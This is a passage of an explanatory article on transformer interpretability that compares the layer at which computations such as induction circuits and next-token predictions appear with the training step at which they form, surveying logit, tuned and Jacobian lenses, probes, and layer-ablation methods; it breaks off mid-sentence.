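# Where a language model's computation is built across its layers, and when it forms during training

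## Two orders: layers in one forward pass, and steps in training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Almost all current ones are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, one after another. A small research model may have 6 layers, while OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. Numbers called weights determine what each layer computes. They start out random, and training adjusts them in many thousands of small steps until the predictions are good.

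Each computation in a trained model happens at certain layers of the forward pass, and the weights behind it formed at some point in training. Computations can therefore be ordered in two ways. *Depth order* ranks them by the layer at which each is first readable, or first has a causal effect, in a trained model. *Training order* ranks them by the point in training at which each first appears. A natural guess is that the two orders match, with simple computations in early layers and early in training, and complex ones in later layers and later in training, but this has to be tested empirically. The answer matters for AI safety because someone who hopes to catch an unwanted capability early has to decide whether to look in early layers or early in training.

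### How a transformer builds a prediction

The input to a transformer is a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector then runs through the whole stack, and each layer adds something to it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + g_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the vector as it enters layer l, and g_l(h_l) is what layer l computes from it. The running vector at each token position is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, it equals the original token vector plus the sum of every layer's output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so layer 20 can use something that layer 2 added even if the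 layers in between didn't use it.

After the last layer, a matrix called the *unembedding* turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit gets a higher predicted probability.

Each layer contains *attention heads* and a *feed-forward block*, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at this position and every earlier one. Positions whose keys match the query better get larger attention weights, and the weights add up to one. The head then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP works on each position separately, transforming the information already there. The heads in one layer run in parallel on the same input, so no head can use the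 output of another head in that layer.

### A circuit of two heads

A reader who sees the five tokens "Orla", "Finch", "smiled", a full stop, and "Orla" again would expect "Finch" next. If the name is invented, the model cannot have learned the pairing from its training data and has to get it from the text.

Elhage and colleagues worked out how many layers this takes by studying very small transformers with attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. A model with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A model with one attention layer can also raise the probability of tokens that occurred earlier, but it does so without regard to what came before them. Two layers allow a much better method, which uses one head from each layer.

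The lower of the two is a *previous-token head*. At position 2 it attends to position 1 and adds information about that token to the residual stream. The vector at position 2 now encodes both its own token, "Finch", and the token before it, "Orla". The upper one is an *induction head*. At position 5, where the current token is "Orla", its query matches keys that encode "preceded by Orla". Position 2 has such a key, so the induction head puts most of its attention there and copies "Finch" into the residual stream at position 5. The unembedding turns this into a higher logit for "Finch".

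The procedure doesn't depend on the particular names, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise the attended token's logit.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components, like these two heads, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The basic test of a proposed circuit is *ablation*, which means removing or replacing a component and measuring how the output changes. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) applied this test to the lower half of the induction circuit in two models with about a billion parameters (weights) each. In Pythia 1B, removing eight previous-token heads cut accuracy on synthetic repeated sequences from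 4.05% to zero, while removing matched random heads left it at 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, removing nine previous-token heads cut accuracy from 1.00% to zero. The OLMo result is weak evidence by itself, because accuracy was already near zero and removing random heads changed it by more than removing the previous-token heads did. The Pythia result is clearer, and it is consistent with the upper head depending on the lower one.

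Ablating the upper half can do more visible damage. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting patterned token sequences. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. With its induction heads zeroed, a 3-billion-parameter model lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance.

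Larger models also tend to have many copies of the induction mechanism. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranked heads by how strongly their attention follows the induction pattern. The top five are in layers 4, 5 and 8 of the 12-layer Pythia-160M, and between layers 3 and 13 of the 32-layer Pythia-2.8B. Across the models it tested, ablating the top five removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from repetition. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) also found induction heads spread across the layers of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models. Induction therefore happens over a range of layers, and a study of depth order has to choose a rule for where that range begins.

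### Why the wiring leaves the order of learning open

In any one copy of this circuit, the previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head. Otherwise, its output would not be available when the induction head computes its keys.

At each training step, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and an algorithm compares the predictions with the real tokens and slightly adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce the error. The upper layers therefore learn at the same time as the lower ones, and the two heads need not form in a fixed order. The previous-token head might form first, since knowing the preceding token helps with many other predictions, and an upper head might later come to use the trace. Or an upper head might start as a crude copier of earlier tokens and become an induction head once a usable trace appears below it. Both might also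 improve together, a little at each step.

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, states that previous-token heads develop first. Only evidence from training can settle this, because the architecture shows that the finished circuit needs both heads in that arrangement, but not which head formed first.

### Readable, causal, visible

There is a further complication, which is that a computation can be "present" in more than one sense.

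Information is *readable* if it can be recovered from a model's activations (the vectors inside it during a forward pass). The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to recover a given piece of information. If a probe trained on the residual stream at position 2 can name the preceding token from layer 1 upwards, that token is readable from layer 1. A probe measures whether information is available, but not whether the model uses it, a limit that *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls well established. For example, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer, using trials the model had answered wrongly. In one setting, a task with competing variables, the probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

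Ablation tests whether a component has a *causal effect*. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared this directly with decodability. It split a model's activations into features and ranked them in two ways, by their weight in a probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Many features that mattered to the probe were mainly readouts with little influence on behaviour, though a smaller shared set consistently affected both. But ablation can understate the role a component normally plays, because other heads may compensate when it is removed, as the five-head experiment suggests.

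The *behaviour* itself may appear, meaning that the model outputs "Finch". In a forward pass this happens only after the last layer, although researchers can also ask what the model would have predicted had it stopped at an earlier one. In training, the behaviour first appears at its own step.

Suppose that partway through training a model has a good previous-token head but no induction head yet. A probe would find the trace left by the previous-token head, but removing that head would not hurt the completion of repeated names, because the model cannot complete them yet. In this case, the trace would be readable before it had a causal role and before the behaviour appeared. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, that internal and behavioural changes need not coincide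 or be equally abrupt. A fair comparison of the order across layers with the order in training therefore has to use the same measure for both. If a study compares the layers at which a probe first succeeds with the training steps at which behaviour first appears, a mismatch may come from the measures alone.

### The models whose training history is public

Anyone who has a model's final weights can probe its layers and ablate its heads. Studying the order in which computations form during training also requires *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved during training, which are harder to get. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" releases, which provide the finished model, from "fully open" ones, which also provide the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, point out that researchers without intermediate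 checkpoints must either work with the final model or train their own from scratch, which is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 processors.

Researchers therefore rely on a few model families. *Pythia*, by Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), describes a family built for this kind of research. It has models of eight sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. One Pythia step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps. Amber comes from the LLM360 project. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory; *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes its second generation and *Olmo 3* its third. OLMoE, by Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), is a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 64 small feed-forward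 blocks instead of one large one, and only 8 of them run for each token.

| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | about 300 billion | 154 per model: the start, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 steps |
| Amber | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 360, about 3.5 billion tokens apart |
| OLMoE | 6.9 billion, of which 1.3 billion active per token | 5.1 trillion | 244, every 5,000 steps (about 21 billion tokens) |
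| OLMo 2 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | up to 6 trillion | released with data, code and logs |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion before later stages | all intermediate checkpoints, for every stage |

With checkpoints spaced this far apart, researchers can order slow developments well but can hardly order fast early ones at all. In Olsson and colleagues' models, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. If the same window held for Pythia, it would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400 and include only one public checkpoint, at step 2,000. OLMoE's first checkpoint after the start of training comes at 20 billion tokens, according to *Output Dilution* (2026), and on the same timing its induction heads would already have formed by then.

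Recent work still depends on these releases. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Pythia, Amber and Amber's code-oriented sibling Crystal because their checkpoints are public and relatively closely spaced. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used Pythia, two OLMo generations and a set of GPT-2 models that a Stanford team had trained from different random starts, which helps show whether an order comes from the training method or from chance in a single run. Newer open models include *Apertus 1.5* (2026), with its major intermediate checkpoints, and the 16-billion-parameter model of the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), with checkpoints from each major stage of training. Checkpoints that far apart are better for comparing stages than for finding when a circuit forms. All these models are small compared with the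 leading commercial systems, whose developers keep the training history private.

### Two questions

Whether the two orders agree matters in practice because final weights are common and training checkpoints are rare. If computations in low layers reliably formed early, researchers could estimate a model's training history from its final weights. If the orders differ, that estimate would be unreliable, because a capability that first becomes readable in a low layer may have formed late in training.

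The second question is which order helps someone find an unwanted capability early. An operator running a finished model could look for a warning in the lower or middle layers before the output leaves the system, while a developer could look for one in the training checkpoints before the model shows the behaviour at all. Kendiukhov favours the developer's approach and compares the study of finished models to an autopsy. This approach is appealing because capabilities can appear abruptly, which Olsson and colleagues single out as a safety concern. But, as Barez and colleagues caution, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give advance notice is retrospective, because researchers found the mechanism in the trained model first and then traced it back through the saved checkpoints.

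## Reading the prediction at each layer

Ordering computations by depth requires a measurement at every layer. One option is to use a lens, a tool that estimates which token the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. Lenses take little compute because one forward pass gives a reading for every layer and every token of a text. But two lenses can give very different readings of the same layer, so the choice of lens affects any claim about where in the model a prediction appears.

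### The logit lens

A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens* in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post about OpenAI's GPT-2. Normally the residual stream goes through all the layers, then through a normalisation step that rescales it, and then through the unembedding W_U. The logit lens takes the residual stream h_l at an intermediate layer and skips straight to those last two steps:

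logits_l = W_U Norm(h_l)

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If three tokens have logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

The logit lens leaves out everything that layer l and the layers above it would add. The method works only if the middle layers already hold predictions in the format that the unembedding reads, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. In a thought experiment from the original post, every layer rotates the vector before doing anything else. Such a model could behave exactly like GPT-2 and lose no information, yet the lens would return nonsense. The post suggests that GPT-2 mostly keeps one format because a layer that adds little leaves the format as it was, and because a common training penalty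 on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the earliest readings were sometimes nonsense and sometimes words of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the token the model would finally predict usually ranked near the top. Copying was an exception. One prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to the last word. The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word reached the top only in the very last layers. The lens shows when the copied word takes on the format of an output, which may happen well after the model has matched the repeated phrase.

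### The tuned lens

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on several other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often just the input token.

They also found it biased. To measure this, they averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared the result with the average of the model's final output. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions p and q are identical and grows as q gives less probability to the tokens that p favours:

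KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q(v)], summed over all tokens v

For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the gap between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues blame what they call representational drift, meaning that different layers hold the same information in different directions of the residual stream. Their remedy, the *tuned lens*, adds a learned correction for each layer:

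TunedLens_l(h_l) = W_U Norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

The matrix A_l and the vector b_l form an affine map, which can only rotate, stretch and shift the residual stream. Training keeps the model's own weights fixed and adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final output to the lens's reading. The target is the model's own output, not the true next token, so training doesn't reward the lens for answers that the model doesn't give.

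A learned map could still rely on directions that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens, erased each one from the model's residual stream, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). The lens and the model therefore depend on largely the same directions, at least in that layer.

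### From readings to an onset layer

Take the earlier prompt that ends with the second "Orla", and suppose that only three tokens have any chance of coming next. An invented model with four layers might give these readings:

| After layer | "the" | "smiled" | "Finch" | KL to final output (bits) | Rank of "Finch" | Top-2 overlap with final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 3 | 1 of 2 |
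| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 2 |

The last three columns show the measures usually plotted across layers. KL compares the layer's whole distribution with the final one, rank gives the layer's ranking of the final top token, and top-k overlap counts how many of the final top k tokens are already in the layer's top k.

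An *onset layer* is the first layer where a chosen measure passes a threshold. Here it is layer 2 if "Finch" must be in the top two, layer 3 if it must be first, and layer 4 if the KL divergence must fall below 0.1 bits. In real models a token can reach the top, drop back and return, so researchers have to choose between the first time it crosses the threshold and the last.

### Frequent words first

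*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models continued Wikipedia passages. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of those ten was the top prediction more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. Almost 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer. When the top token after layer 1 was outside the thousand most frequent, it changed nearly every time.

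Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". In their account, early layers have gathered little context, so they predict tokens that are common in any text, and later layers replace these guesses with tokens that fit the passage.

The onset layers differ by word type in the same way. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives got there closer to layer 20. Part of this gap comes from how the measure works. A lens that always returned "the" would be right from layer 1 onward whenever "the" was the answer, so an early onset for "the" is weak evidence that the model has worked out the answer early. Gupta and colleagues got similar results using the last crossing, but that measure has the same problem.

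Facts are a better test, since names are rarely among the most common tokens. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Single-token answers took about 15 layers. "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text, so the order fits the idea that harder predictions need more layers. These figures cover only answers that the model got right. When the models recalled a wrong fact, later tokens still tended to become the top prediction in earlier layers, but multi-token answers no longer needed more layers than single-token ones.

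On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens showed the permitted answers A, B, C and D rising to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the model, which chose among them later. The study's strongest evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on a lens. Gupta and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the answer position with one from a different task, in which the permitted answers were "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they did this in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in the later layers. The lens predicted where this switch would happen in three of the four models. In Llama 3 8B it put the switch too late, because near misses such as "neutral" took up places in the top ranks.

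### Are the early frequent words real?

The early dominance of frequent tokens disappears under the logit lens, which mostly ranks rare tokens first in the early layers of the same models. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode those layers. Nearly all the tokens in a vocabulary of tens of thousands are rare, so a meaningless reading will usually rank a rare token first.

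However, the tuned lens itself might produce frequent tokens whatever the residual stream contains, because those tokens carry a lot of weight in its training. In one of two checks, Gupta and colleagues compared the average probability that the lens gives each token with that token's average probability in the final output, and found a close match. This shows that the lens doesn't inflate frequent tokens overall, but a lens that ignored the passage and always returned average frequencies would pass the same test.

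Their other check is more convincing. They trained a new tuned lens in which the token "the" counted a thousand times less, about as much as a moderately common word. In the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top token. They also point out that every layer's map is trained with the same objective, yet frequent tokens dominate only in the early layers.

The weighting of frequent tokens in training therefore probably doesn't explain the pattern. The simplest explanation is that early layers contain little information about the next token, so the best available readout predicts frequent tokens. These readings can't show whether later layers use an early "the" or simply outweigh it.

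### Three phases in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained lenses of the same kind for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each map in these lenses corrects some directions of the residual stream much more strongly than others. Lombardo and colleagues treated the most strongly corrected directions as the ones that carry a layer's predictive information. They measured how closely each layer's set of directions aligns with the next layer's, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical).

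Going up through the layers, this similarity rises, levels off and then falls. They divided the models into three phases accordingly:

| Phase | Average share of layers | Final token on top, learned lens | Final token on top, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 20% | rises from about 20% to 35% | about 1% |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59% | rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Focal Convergence | 21% | higher still | 30–50% |

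In the seeding phase, layers add new directions to the residual stream, and several candidate tokens are present at once. In the hoisting phase, the number of directions in use stays roughly steady while one candidate strengthens relative to the others. In the convergence phase, layers make much larger additions, up to ten times the earlier size, which put that candidate into the format the unembedding uses.

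In deeper models, most of the extra layers go to the middle phase, hoisting. For each additional layer, this phase grew by 0.89 layers in Qwen2.5 and by 0.62 in OLMo 2. The division into exactly three phases is less certain, because the procedure looks for one boundary in each half of the curve and so always returns three phases. The main evidence for the division is that single-peaked curves fit the data well. Lombardo and colleagues also ran no interventions, so phase names like "seeding" are interpretations of what the layers do.

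The gap between the two lenses matters more for depth order than the number of phases does. Some of the learned lens's early successes are probably common words that it would rank highly in any passage. But by the end of the middle phase, it ranks the model's final prediction first more than half the time, while the logit lens does so at most 10% of the time. The logit lens would therefore place the onset of many predictions in the last fifth of the model, even though a learned lens can read them much earlier.

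### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

A token can rank first at one layer and then be overwritten by later layers. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that information the model relies on may also never appear as a top token. Lens readings are "fundamentally correlational rather than causal", as Barez and colleagues put it, so a reading alone can't show which information the model relies on.

A model can encode the correct count in a letter-counting task and still give the wrong answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on prompts such as "The number of 'p's in apple is". The models did little better than the 33% expected by chance. Yet linear probes on the word's last token recovered the correct count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly.

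Some of this information was lost before it reached the position where the model predicts. Late layers then pushed the prediction further toward the wrong answer. Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention heads widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and its MLP by about 8. Treating the probe's early success as the onset of counting ability would therefore credit these models with a skill they don't show.

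*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) measured how often a right answer is readable when the model fails to give it. Depending on the model, the answer was readable in 23–42% of failures with the logit lens, 33–43% with a tuned lens and 27–31% with a trained probe. A control probe trained on random labels flagged 10–15% of failures, so part of the effect is chance. The methods also differed in which answers were readable. Of the failures flagged by either lens, only 36–59% were flagged by both.

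The tuned lens is weak at showing intermediate steps. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The readings went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then to "seven", and in the final layers to the next piece of the sentence. Training a lens to match the final output does little to make it show "nine", since the model isn't about to write that word. On prompts with unspoken steps like this, the paper found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output.

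The experiment used a different tool, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it works out how a small change in the residual stream there would change the final residual stream, at the same position and at later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts. The resulting matrix J_l stands in for all the remaining layers:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U Norm(J_l h_l))

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens if J_l leaves the vector unchanged. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit in a single token. It is better than the tuned lens for finding the layer where a step in a chain of reasoning happens, but the tuned lens is better for finding where the final prediction settles.

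### Lenses on training checkpoints

Taking the same readings at successive checkpoints could show how depth order develops during training. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a browser tool that takes such readings with the logit lens, including for three small Pythia models. In Pythia-70M, all tokens had nearly equal probability at step 16. By step 64, the top prediction was one of five common tokens, including the comma and "the", in 67% of readings across all layers and positions. By step 512, that share had fallen to 36%.

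Models therefore learn to predict frequent tokens before rarer ones during training, much as Gupta and colleagues found that frequent tokens appear first across layers. The two patterns may be related, but the result across layers comes from the tuned lens and disappears under the logit lens, which Okada and colleagues used.

Facts came later and less steadily than code, idioms and grammar. A simple code completion first became the top prediction at step 1,000, and idioms and grammatical agreement followed at steps 2,000 to 3,000. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, but it then lost its place for much of the run and was on top at only 10 of 38 checkpoints. "Washington" first reached the top at step 32,000. This order rests on a handful of prompts. It also comes from the last layer, where the logit lens is identical to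 the model's output, so it describes the model's behaviour, not its inner layers.

Readings from the inner layers are harder to compare across checkpoints because the unembedding also changes during training. Suppose layer 3 of a six-layer model produces the same vector at two checkpoints, but only the later unembedding decodes it as "Tokyo". The logit lens would show the onset moving from layer 6 to layer 3, even though the first three layers had learned nothing new.

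A tuned lens fitted to one checkpoint has the same problem at another checkpoint, so researchers would have to refit it each time, with the same text and the same amount of training. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, but fine-tuning changes a model much less than training from random weights does. Refitting also takes time. With two graphics processors, Lombardo and colleagues needed a few hours to fit a lens to a 1-billion-parameter model and about four days for one with 32 billion. Okada and colleagues leave the tuned lens to future work.

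Even if the lens is refitted, onset layers are hard to compare across training because the final output it is fitted to match also changes. Early in training, that output mostly reflects which tokens are common, so a tuned lens could match it from the first layer, and the onset layer would be 1. As the output became more specific, the onset would move to later layers even if no computation had changed layers. Tracking the rank of one fixed answer, such as "Tokyo", avoids this problem, but only once the model has learned the answer.

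Storing checkpoints in compressed form can produce a false trend across training. When Okada and colleagues compressed Pythia-70M's weights to 8-bit numbers, the top token at the last layer matched the uncompressed model's 88% of the time at step 8,000 but only 52% of the time at the end of training.

Belrose and colleagues fitted lenses only to the final checkpoint of Pythia 12B, so the readout did not change between checkpoints. For each question in eleven multiple-choice tasks, they compared the layer after which the lens's top answer stopped changing with the training step after which the model's own answer stopped changing. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive in every task, from 0.16 to 0.66, so questions whose answers settled later in training tended to need more layers. With the logit lens, two of the eleven correlations were negative. On a task about whether two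 questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

The tuned-lens result is evidence that the order across layers matches the order in training, but it compares questions within a task rather than different kinds of computation. Belrose and colleagues treat the number of layers a prediction takes to settle as a measure of how hard the question is, and later work suggests that this link is weak. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) tested five models, including Llama 3 8B, and found that wrong answers settled later than right ones in 97% of comparisons, though 80% of the correlations were below 0.3.

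## Removing layers one by one and cumulatively

Lens readings can't show whether the model needs a particular layer, so researchers also use ablation. The result of ablating a layer depends on what they replace it with and which other layers are missing.

### What each kind of removal leaves behind

Layer l normally adds its output g_l(h_l) to the residual stream. An *identity bypass* leaves that addition out, so the next layer receives the same vector that layer l received:

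h_(l+1) = h_l

Removing a layer leaves everything that earlier layers added to the residual stream in place. *Zero ablation* replaces a component's output with zeros. For a whole layer, this is the same as an identity bypass, because the next layer receives the removed layer's input, h_l, unchanged. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with its average over many texts, so the next layer receives h_l plus a constant vector.

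Suppose a layer adds 5 to one coordinate of the residual stream on every text, then adds 1 if the sentence's subject is plural or subtracts 1 if it is singular. A bypass removes both contributions. It may impair the later layers simply because they were trained with the 5 present. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, mean ablation keeps the 5 and removes only the part that depends on the sentence. *Resample ablation* inserts the component's output from an unrelated text, which keeps the output at a realistic size but brings in information from that text.

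The choice of ablation method also affects the normalisation before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by its size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it most increased the correct logit. The residual stream shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 99% under mean ablation and on 91% under resample ablation. Dividing by a smaller number makes the remaining logits larger, which hides part of the ablation's effect. Zero-ablating another head in the same model sometimes raised the correct logit, although that head had been increasing it.

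### From the top, from the bottom, or in groups

*Cumulative ablation* removes a growing set of layers in a fixed order and records the damage after each removal. A top-down series bypasses the last layer, then the last two, and so on. Once it has bypassed every layer from k upwards, h_k goes straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding. With identity bypasses, this gives the same readings as the logit lens, including nonsense where h_k is in the wrong format for the unembedding. Mean ablation first adds the average outputs of the missing layers to h_k, which makes the series a simple tuned lens with a fixed shift for each layer and no rotation or stretching. Both versions measure how far the prediction has developed by layer k.

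Researchers remove layers from the bottom up by taking out the first layer, then the first two, and so on. The remaining layers have to work from the raw token vectors, so plotting performance against the number of layers removed shows how much they depend on the layers below. Skipping layers entirely is often too crude for this, because removing the first layer alone usually ruins the model, and removing more then makes little measurable difference.

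Removal by groups takes out a block of neighbouring layers, such as layers 9 to 12, and keeps the rest, to test whether the model can work without them. If two layers in the block can each make up for the loss of the other, removing the whole block will reveal this, but removing either layer alone won't.

### When two layers back each other up

Suppose an invented model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, and layers 5 and 6 can each supply the fact it needs.

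| Layers removed | Accuracy | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0 |
| 5 | 87% | 3 |
| 6 | 87% | 3 |
| 5 and 6 | 40% | 50 |

If layer 5 is removed first, it is credited with 3 points and layer 6 with the other 47. Reversing the order swaps these numbers. Averaging the two orders gives each layer 25 points, which is fair but hides the fact that the model loses only 3 points when either layer is removed alone.

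Conclusions about depth order can depend on how layers are removed. Suppose a layer counts as causally important if removing it lowers the score by at least 10 points. In the same model, removing layers one at a time identifies no important layer, while cumulative removal identifies layer 6 from the bottom up and layer 5 from the top down.

Real models show milder versions of this. *No Free Swap* (2026) removed layers from the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Removing layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which adds up to 17.0%. Removing all three together raised it by 22.3%. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) found that this gap grows as more layers are removed. It compared the damage from removing groups of layers together with the sum of the damage from removing each group alone. In Qwen3-1.7B,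 the difference averaged 21% of the joint damage for two groups and 50% for six. The extra damage was largest for neighbouring groups and close to zero for groups more than about 10 layers apart.

Greater harm from removing several layers together than the separate removals would suggest doesn't prove that one layer backs up another. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) points out that removing a layer also changes the input to every layer above it, and that a model may still perform well after one such change but not after several.

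Removing components together can also do less damage than the single removals suggest. In the induction circuit, removing either the previous-token head or the induction head breaks the completion of repeated names. Each removal causes the whole loss, so adding the two counts it twice. *Accordion* (2026) tested a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 separately raised the prediction error by a total of 24.65 units, but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. For sets of three layers that weren't next to each other, the joint increase was within 4% of the sum. The experiment doesn't identify the mechanism, but it shows that single-layer results can't reliably tell us whether the joint effect will be larger or smaller than their sum.

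### Four stages from deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, bypassed each layer, one at a time, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, running layer 5 before layer 4, for example. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy on the top prediction, and swapping middle layers did less harm than bypassing them.

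The first layer was the exception in every model, and removing it spread predictions thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues treat this layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, which would explain why the rest of the network can't work without it. Changing the last layers also did more damage than changing the middle ones, though swapping the last two layers left GPT-2 models' predictions mostly unchanged.

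Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deleting the first layer is catastrophic; early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meaning from context | Probes for word meaning do best in the middle layers, while the logit lens still shows uncertain predictions |
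| Prediction ensembling | Turns that meaning into candidate next tokens | From about the midpoint, the logit lens approaches the final output, and neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Lowers unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common in the last layers, and MLP outputs grow |

In one probe test, the word "bank" appeared in two sentences, and the probe had to classify whether it had the same meaning in both. In another experiment, Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half made the model's predictions more confident, as expected from the sharpening stage.

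The deletion results support only part of this scheme, because they separate a fragile beginning and end from a robust middle but don't divide the middle in two. The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling comes from probes, neuron counts and the logit lens. Since many predictions can be read at earlier layers with a learned lens than with the logit lens, the boundary may partly mark where predictions take on the output format. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries approximate, and note that one layer may take part in several stages and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

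### What the second half of the network does

Deleting a layer and looking only at the final output can't show which other layers used its work. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this directly, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. They ran each problem once normally and once with layer s bypassed. For every later layer l, they then compared what the layer added to the residual stream in the two runs:

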